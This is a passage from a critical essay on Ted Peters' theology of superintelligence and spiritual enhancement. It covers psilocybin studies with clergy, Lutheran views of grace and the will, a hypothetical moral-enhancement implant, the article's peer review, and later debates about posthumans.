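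### Psilocybin and the clergy

Psychedelics are probably the hardest case for Peters, because people who take them often report religious experiences. For *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (2025), Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active drug in "magic mushrooms", to clergy who had never taken a psychedelic. According to Religion News Service, the participants included five rabbis, a Catholic priest, several Protestant ministers and a Muslim leader.

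The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to have two supported sessions soon or to wait. The first dose was 20 mg per 70 kg of body weight, and the second, about a month later, was 20 or 30 mg. Six months after screening, compared with the 16 people still waiting, the 13 in the immediate group reported significantly greater positive changes in their religious practices, attitudes to their religion and effectiveness as religious leaders. Twenty-four people completed both sessions. Sixteen months after the second session, 96 percent of them rated at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 79 percent strongly agreed that the sessions had a positive effect on practices such as prayer and on their daily sense of the sacred.

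These figures are striking, but the trial was small and rather compromised. There was no placebo, so everyone knew who had taken the drug, and people who volunteer for such a study may well hope for a religious experience. The group comparison relied on self-reports. An audit by the Johns Hopkins ethics board found that two unapproved team members, one of them a funder, had taken a direct part in the research, and that another funder had led the qualitative analysis without the board's knowledge. One of the funding bodies grew out of an organization that aimed to make "direct experience of the sacred" more widely available. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, though none of this proves the results wrong.

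Even taken at face value, the results do not refute Peters' main claim. A minister who feels that daily life is sacred has not necessarily become kinder to a difficult parishioner, and the parishioner could judge that better than the minister. The participants had also committed themselves to a religious life long before they took the drug. The trial therefore fits quite well with what Peters says about welcoming aid on a path one has already chosen, but it is weak evidence about whether a drug could start someone on that path.

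The results also depend on which measure is used. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, a placebo-controlled study, scores for sense of purpose rose by 0.53 at first assessment on either of two doses, compared with 0.13 on placebo. Scores for religiousness hardly changed under any treatment. Whether this counts as spiritual enhancement depends on the definition, and under Peters' definition it need not.

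### Grace and the Lutheran account of holiness

The psilocybin results invite a theological question: if a drug did make someone more loving, would that be holiness? Peters gives little help with this in the 2022 article. For the Lutheran teaching behind it, one has to go to his blog posts and to his earlier book *Sin Boldly!*

It begins with justification, God's acceptance of a sinner as righteous, which Lutherans believe comes through faith alone. In Patheos' *Sin 5* (2022), Peters concludes that people whom God has already justified need not justify themselves by claiming to be innocent or blaming a scapegoat. They are still sinners. Luther called this *simul justus et peccator*, at once righteous and a sinner, meaning wholly both. Peters' example is a president who orders a drone strike because he believes that doing nothing would cost more lives. Killing civilians is still wrong, despite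 his good motive. Forgiveness frees a person to act in such a dilemma without pretending to be innocent.

Sanctification is a more awkward subject for Lutherans. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?* (2023), Peters recalls the theologian Gerhard Forde wearing a sweatshirt that read "I Don't Believe in Sanctification". Forde held that justification is a complete gift, which leaves no spiritual progress to make. Peters quotes this with approval and says that the sanctified life is not possible in this life. Taken strictly, this view would mean the answer to the question in the title of his 2022 paper is no, because nothing could lead to spiritual enhancement.

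Peters is less strict about this elsewhere. In the preface to *Sin Boldly!* (Augsburg Fortress), he expects a person who stops self-justifying to find the world more lovable, until compassion becomes "as automatic as the refrigerator door light". Riegel (2017), in a review of the book titled *Justification by faith for fragile and broken souls*, explains that Peters sees little value in the traditional view that God declares the sinner righteous and credits Christ's righteousness to him. Peters prefers to say that Christ comes to live in the soul. He is therefore reluctant to separate justification from sanctification, since the same presence, which we cannot produce ourselves, makes a person both acceptable to God and more loving.

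### Who moves the will?

The 2022 article ends by calling for a "willful decision" to act morally, which is strange given Lutheran teaching on the will. The Lutherans who drew up the Formula of Concord in 1577 denied that the will can begin its own renewal. Before conversion, according to Concordia Publishing House's *The Formula of Concord, Solid Declaration*, a person has "not the least spark of spiritual power" and can contribute no more to conversion than a stone or a lump of clay. Book of Concord's *Free Will*, a shorter statement of the same teaching, also rejects the milder view that the will can add a little of its own once the Spirit has begun the work. Peters relies on Fullam, a Catholic, and Woloschak, an Orthodox writer, whose traditions leave more room for human cooperation. He repeats Gouw's charge of Pelagianism but then says that each of us must decide to live a godly life,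 so a strict Lutheran might wonder whether the charge also applies to Peters.

I think Peters has an adequate defense, though he should have put it in the article. The Formula's dispute is about conversion. Its writers leave people free in outward matters, and they expect converts to practice reading and doing God's word every day, with the Spirit's help. Peters mostly describes someone who has already begun the Christian life. He also says in his Living Lutheran column that the Spirit works "from within us" to empower the choice. So the decision is the person's own, but grace comes first, as Peters rightly had it in 2019.

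But if God may change a person's will, why may a drug not do so? Suppose that someone takes a pill and gladly begins to care about her neighbors. Peters cannot object that the change came from outside her, because grace does too, or that the means was physical, since Lutherans believe that God works through preaching, water, bread and wine. Nor can he object that her kindness would be automatic, since he compares the kindness of the justified to a refrigerator light. Luther says in *The Bondage of the Will*, his reply to Erasmus, that the will acts "not by any compulsion" but by willingness or desire (text on SermonIndex). That explains how God can move a will without forcing it, but it doesn't distinguish grace from the pill, because the woman who took the pill is also acting willingly.

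The better answer comes from *Sin Boldly!*, which describes grace as the presence of someone the believer trusts. If a man betrayed a friend, a drug could stop him from feeling guilty and might even make him more considerate, but it could not reconcile them, because only the friend can forgive him. Likewise, if holiness is fundamentally a restored relationship with God, no change on the human side alone can produce it. This rules out moral effort as firmly as drugs and genetic changes, as one would expect of a Lutheran argument. Luther adds that grace makes the will truly free, as God created it to be, so God is restoring the will rather than tampering with it.

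An atheist will see no reason to accept any of this. Even for a believer, it shows only that a drug cannot replace grace, and a drug might still make people kinder. The Formula allows that people can live outwardly decent lives "to a certain extent" without the Spirit, so a Lutheran could welcome chemically assisted kindness as part of that outward decency. God could presumably use a drug as a means of grace, but Lutherans look for grace where they believe God has promised it, and they know of no such promise about psilocybin.

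### An implant that improves moral judgment

Braden Molhoek has imagined a case that brings these disagreements together, a brain implant that improves people's moral deliberation so that they make better decisions. He works with Robert John Russell in Berkeley on a project that asks whether AI could become virtuous and, the question the implant addresses, whether it could help a person become virtuous, as Peters explains in Patheos' *AI and Sin* (2025). In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, Peters adds that better decisions could become a habit, and the habit could become a virtue.

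Suppose a manager who is quick to blame his staff gets such an implant. Whenever something goes wrong, it prompts him to ask what he does not yet know and how the matter looks to the person he is about to shout at. He is still free to shout, and in the first month he often does. After five years, he asks the questions before the prompt arrives, and his staff no longer fear him.

Walker would count this as a success, since the manager now has an enduring pattern of better behavior. He might ask why anyone should wait for middle age and surgery if genetic selection could give people a better start. I suspect he would not mind much if the manager needed the implant for the rest of his life.

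It would matter to Fullam. By her account of virtue, the obvious test is to switch the implant off. If the manager still stops to ask, and understands why he should, he has acquired a virtue by practicing with the implant's help. If he goes back to shouting, he was only following its good advice. The result depends largely on whether the implant assists his moral judgment or replaces it, a distinction Volkman and Gabriels draw in *AI moral enhancement*. They object to AI that replaces human judgment because it presumes that we already know many moral answers we are still working out. Such an implant would also leave the manager with nothing to practice.

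Peters' answer is harder to predict because he earlier imagined a different kind of implant. In 2021 and 2023 he described a chip that supplied information and left "deliberation, decision and action" to its owner. Molhoek's implant helps with the deliberation. Peters does not object to that in 2025, but he insists that virtue would remain the pursuit of a human self, and he cites Christopher Reilly's warning that reliance on AI encourages sloth. So he could probably agree with Fullam that the manager had become more virtuous. He would then ask what the manager loved. A man can learn to treat his staff well because it keeps them from resigning, and even sincere consideration for them is not yet love of God. If the manager had first resolved, by grace, to love the people who worked for him, and had the implant fitted because he kept failing, Peters would have good reason to welcome it. But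 he would have to give up his 2023 statement that experts agree no enhancement by AI or IA could lead to holiness "or even moral virtue".

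## How the article was received and how Peters' views developed

Four anonymous reviewers read Peters' draft, and the journal published their reports and his replies alongside *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?* The first reviewer called the paper "an excellent survey", and the third began, "Wonderful article!" The second, who raised the straw-man objection and the dilemma about an AI that is both unintelligent and dangerous, wanted major revisions to two sections. The fourth thought the paper was unsuitable for the journal.

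### What the reviewers changed

Even the first reviewer complained that Peters quoted so many people that the quotations sometimes crowded out his own insights. The reviewer also found the many very short paragraphs journalistic. Peters combined some of the paragraphs but did not respond to the complaint about quotations, and the published article still contains a great many of them.

The third reviewer worried that the ending, where Peters ranks the love of the heart above the genius of the mind, could sound sentimental, and noted that Deuteronomy and Matthew both tell believers to love God with the mind as well. Peters added the verses. They complicate his argument a little, because if the mind has a part in loving God, a better mind might help, and Peters does not explain how.

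The second reviewer had the most effect. Peters had called his draft *Spiritual Enhancement through Superintelligence? Really?*, and the reviewer found the title dismissive, the tone condescending and many of the claims unargued. Peters changed the title and rewrote the worst passages, saying he wanted to respect people who work in AI and transhumanism. He acknowledged Bostrom's concern for freedom and dignity, expanded the section on love, and added a definition of spirituality. The reviewer had asked whether the definition should include prayer, contemplation and awe. Leaving them out made Peters' conclusion easier to defend, because a drug can more plausibly produce awe than love of neighbor.

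Peters did not reply to the reviewer's complaint that the section listing the public theologian's five concerns looked like "recycled material". He had published nearly the same list in 2019. In the second round, the reviewer thanked Peters for taking the criticism seriously and called the result "very positive". This praise was for the revision and does not mean that the argument had persuaded the reviewer.

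The fourth reviewer considered the argument useful only to Christians who accept its theology uncritically. The reviewer also complained that Peters discussed AI and genetic engineering together and did not know AI researchers' debates over the meaning of intelligence. The reviewer wrote that when the subject is AI, "nobody cares" whether the Christian community is based on love. In his reply, Peters first thanked the reviewer for pointing out typos, though the published report mentions none. He then said that Christian theology has long revered reason, so pointing to the "preeminent place of love" could have some value today.

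This is a good answer for Christians, but it concedes much of the complaint because it defends the article as a correction within theology, while Peters' idea of public theology requires some benefit to non-Christians too. He could have replied that an atheist engineer has good reason to care whether a more capable system would also have better aims, which is the subject of his first premise. The criticism about AI research is harder to answer because Peters relied so much on magazine reports and friends in the industry.

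### A reprint and a few citations

In November 2022, the publisher of *Religions* republished the special issue as a 147-page book, edited by Trothen and Mercer. Peters' article is the last of its eleven chapters. Because the book includes the whole issue, the reprint is not evidence of what readers thought of the article.

The editors' preface to the *Religions* volume says that the first five chapters concern spirituality and the other six, including Peters', concern Christianity. The opening chapter, by Cole-Turner, comes 124 pages before Peters' and is about psychedelics, which are the hardest case for Peters' argument and which the second reviewer had accused him of ignoring. Cole-Turner recalls that Huston Smith asked in 1964 whether drugs have religious import, and complains that very few scholars of religion took up the question.

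Later scholars seem to have made little use of the article. Eduardo Cruz cites it twice in passing in one paragraph of *Sustaining Human Vulnerability at the Crossroads of the Sciences of the Self* (2024), first for Peters' view of spirituality and then for his claim that a healthy spiritual life requires an embodied self who deliberates, decides and acts. In the first citation, Cruz reports that for Peters healthy spirituality conforms the human will to God's. Peters' draft had said that it "synthesizes" the two, but he changed the word when the second reviewer objected.

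Cruz draws much more on Peters' other writings, especially his defense of the self against the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who regards the self as a model that the brain makes. Cruz himself worries that AI might one day read people's minds, and he hopes that the hidden and unreliable parts of human thought will protect us. He also thinks that spirituality depends heavily on intuition and the unconscious, and that Peters defends the self only as something conscious and rational. This criticism is a little awkward for Peters, who wanted an account of spirituality that did not rest on reason alone, because his phrase "deliberation, decision and action" seems to describe a conscious, rational process.

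Cruz also quotes the theologian Marius Dorobantu, who suggests that a creature with too much cold rational power might be *less* able to reflect a God who loves. Dorobantu says people seek each other out because they are incomplete and mortal, and a creature that always calculated the best outcome would probably avoid the risk of doing so. This goes further than Peters, who said only that superintelligence would have no necessary effect on spiritual growth. It also assumes that superintelligence would remove the need for other people, which there is reason to doubt because Bostrom's posthumans still could not simply arrange to be loved.

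Other writers on theology and AI know Peters mainly through different works. *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age* (Amo Usanos and Farrugia, 2026), a long article in the same journal, lists two of his other publications but not this one. Peters also omits it from the references of his 2024 article on Christian transhumanism and his 2025 article on human dignity, and in 2026 he was still listing *The Ebullient Transhumanist*. He may see the 2022 article as a restatement of his earlier work.

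### When to leave the train

In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024), Peters came closer to saying when a theologian should part ways with transhumanism. He objects to the phrase "Christian transhumanism" because the noun makes transhumanism the main commitment. He prefers "Transhumanist Christianity", in which Christians decide what to take from the movement based on their mission, and he compares the theologian to a shopper feeling the avocados. He says the theologian should thank God for human creativity, treat technology only as a tool, and be realistic about sin while relying on grace for salvation.

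Peters hardly mentioned grace in the 2022 argument, but here he uses it to raise a further objection to the posthuman future. He argues that a person who lived forever in a computer would still be a sinner, so technological immortality would "only extend original sin indefinitely". This is also why he does not consider endless life a substitute for resurrection, which for him means eternal life with God.

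Peters takes his test of acceptable enhancement from Benedikt Paul Göcke, a scholar in Bochum who argues for a "moderate" transhumanism. Göcke would let people improve their physical and mental capacities as long as they remain free moral agents and nobody replaces humanity with posthumans. Peters largely agrees, though he thinks Göcke pays too little attention to sin. By this test, Molhoek's implant is acceptable as long as the manager can ignore it, but an implant that forced him to be kind would not be. The rule against replacement is harder to apply, because a long series of acceptable improvements might eventually produce a posthuman with no obvious place to stop along the way.

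Peters is less convincing when he cites Bostrom to show that technology cannot set its own ultimate goals. Bostrom had described a "Hail Mary" approach, in which people would try to give an AI the goal of following other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse. Peters concludes that the highest value must come from human beings, because people would give the AI this goal. But they would supply little more than an instruction to defer to the other AIs, which would supply the rest. Peters also takes "Hail Mary" to mean that the value is comprehensive, but in American football the term means a desperate long throw at the end of a game.

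### Could a machine be religious?

By 2025, Peters was less sure that a machine would always be a tool. In *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity*, he asks whether a machine could have a spiritual life, a question that the title of his 2022 article suggested but the article mostly left aside. Under his selfhood criterion, the answer depends on whether a machine self could emerge, and he worries that safety rules might prevent anyone from finding out.

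The rules he has in mind would keep AI under human control. Anthony Aguirre, for example, proposes closing the "gates" to autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than humans. In May 2025, a group of American evangelical leaders likewise asked President Trump to support powerful AI tools but not autonomous machines that nobody knows how to control. Peters understands the case for safety, but he sees two moral dangers. People might prevent a new kind of neighbor from existing in order to keep their own place at the top, or they might create one and enslave it, denying it the dignity that, following Kant, he thinks every person deserves.

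Peters does not explain how anyone would recognize a machine self. He calls its possibility an empirical question in one sentence and an ontological question in the next. Without a test, people could abandon every guardrail, build extremely powerful machines and still not know whether any had a self. The rules he discusses also limit capability and independence, which are not the same as selfhood. If even a microbe has goals of its own, as he believes, a self might not require superintelligence, and researchers could look for one in less capable systems that pose no threat.

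The religious thinkers Peters surveys disagree about whether a robot could join them in worship. Hardev Singh Virk, a Sikh, says no, because God gave consciousness only to humans. Daekyung Jung, a Korean Christian, thinks religion may have begun as a way for self-maintaining creatures to face their own finitude, in which case a self-aware machine with a soft robotic body might develop it too. Primož Krašovec sees the machine's lack of a self as an ideal, since Buddhists regard the self as the source of craving. Peters also counts the theologian Anna Puzio among those who say yes, but in the sentence he quotes she says only that robots can have religious functions, which a church organ has without being able to worship.

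Peters quotes Dorobantu here as well. If a real self can exist without biology, which Dorobantu calls "a big if", then Christians should be glad to have new neighbors to love. In 2022 Peters had asked whether greater intelligence would make people more loving, and now he was asking whether an intelligent machine might be someone they ought to love.

### "Really?" again

Peters wrote about the promises of technology again on Substack, where he posts as tedp. In *Technological Salvation?* (2026), he uses thesis, antithesis and synthesis, a scheme he credits to Hegel. The thesis is that AI will bring utopia and transhumanism will bring immortality. The antithesis is that such hopes are idolatrous. The full title of the series, *Technological Salvation? Really?*, includes "really", the word Peters had removed for the second reviewer.

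Theologians who favor the synthesis regard technical skill as a gift from God, to be used for God's purposes. They can therefore see AI, amplified intelligence and even H+ as tools for ministry, "with which we become virtuous witnesses to divine love and grace". Peters presents this as the view of a group, but he is plainly sympathetic, and it fits what he said about technology in 2024. The wording is more favorable to technology than his 2023 claim that no enhancement could lead even to moral virtue. He may mean only that people already committed to serving others can use AI to do it.

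The post also gives a broader picture of transhumanism than the 2022 article did. Peters quotes Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who wants humans to become like God by raising one another up as "compassionate creators", and who could hardly be accused of caring only about intelligence. Peters' main charge is now that transhumanists expect technology to provide a salvation that only God can give.

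Peters titled his chapter in the 2026 collection *Technologies of the Future Self* "Our Future Self: Cyber Enhancement and Spiritual Transformation". He had used "enhancement" for spiritual change in his 2022 title, but here he uses it for technology and "transformation" for the spirit, much as Cole-Turner had distinguished the two terms.

### Mercer and the posthuman species

Peters then invited colleagues to debate whether society should support AI for enhancing humanity "and even generating a posthuman species". Several of them responded to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson*, Peters quotes Leo's warning against "a purely technical form of salvation". Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism who opposes the proposition, welcomes the pope's call for regulation and describes transhumanism as a plan to make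 humanity obsolete. Gouw replies that she conflates AI, enhancement and posthumanism, and that an AI that helps diagnose cancer does not replace anyone. The fourth reviewer had made a similar complaint about Peters.

Mercer, who had co-edited the special issue, took the affirmative side in August 2026. In *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Calvin Mercer*, he agrees with Leo that AI must safeguard human beings, but he does not think this rules out even radical enhancement. He argues that human dignity comes from God, not intelligence, so a more intelligent species would not take it away. He also warns that concern for humanity can turn into pride if people assume that only beings like themselves could matter spiritually. He says theologians have made room for intelligent aliens and could do the same for posthumans. This argument is well suited to Peters, who has written about extraterrestrial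 life himself.

Mercer also appeals to Paul's passage on the "spiritual body", which Peters had cited in 2022 to defend the importance of embodiment. Mercer admits that Paul was not thinking of modern technology, but says the passage makes radical enhancement "theologically thinkable".

Mercer qualifies his argument. He warns that technology can become an idol and that posthuman life would not remove the need for justice and community. He also says that enhancement does not guarantee a better future, and that its moral direction will depend on discernment and good government. He claims only that Christians may legitimately welcome posthumans, not that they must. His point about moral direction is close to Peters' own "not automatically", although Mercer is arguing for the other side.

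Peters headed his response a rebuttal, but it is mostly agreement. He first asks whether posthuman superintelligence is possible. He cites the theologian Paul Chung's view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have nearly brought us there, and concludes that it is "realistic to speculate" about the posthuman. In 2022 he had wanted to show that the vision was unrealistic. In 2025 he called superintelligence unlikely but not impossible, and gave the fact that language models work purely statistically as a reason to doubt that they would produce a self. Chung now gives the fact that they work statistically as a reason to credit them with modeling the world. Having a self is different from modeling the world, but Peters does not discuss how the two are related.

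Peters then endorses Mercer's warning that technology cannot save people from sin, writing that "Calvin Mercer is right about this". He probably should have said more, because he never says whether society should help to create a posthuman species. Göcke's moderate transhumanism, which Peters had largely endorsed two years earlier, rules out replacing humanity with posthumans. Mercer imagines humans and posthumans living side by side, and Peters does not say whether he would accept that.
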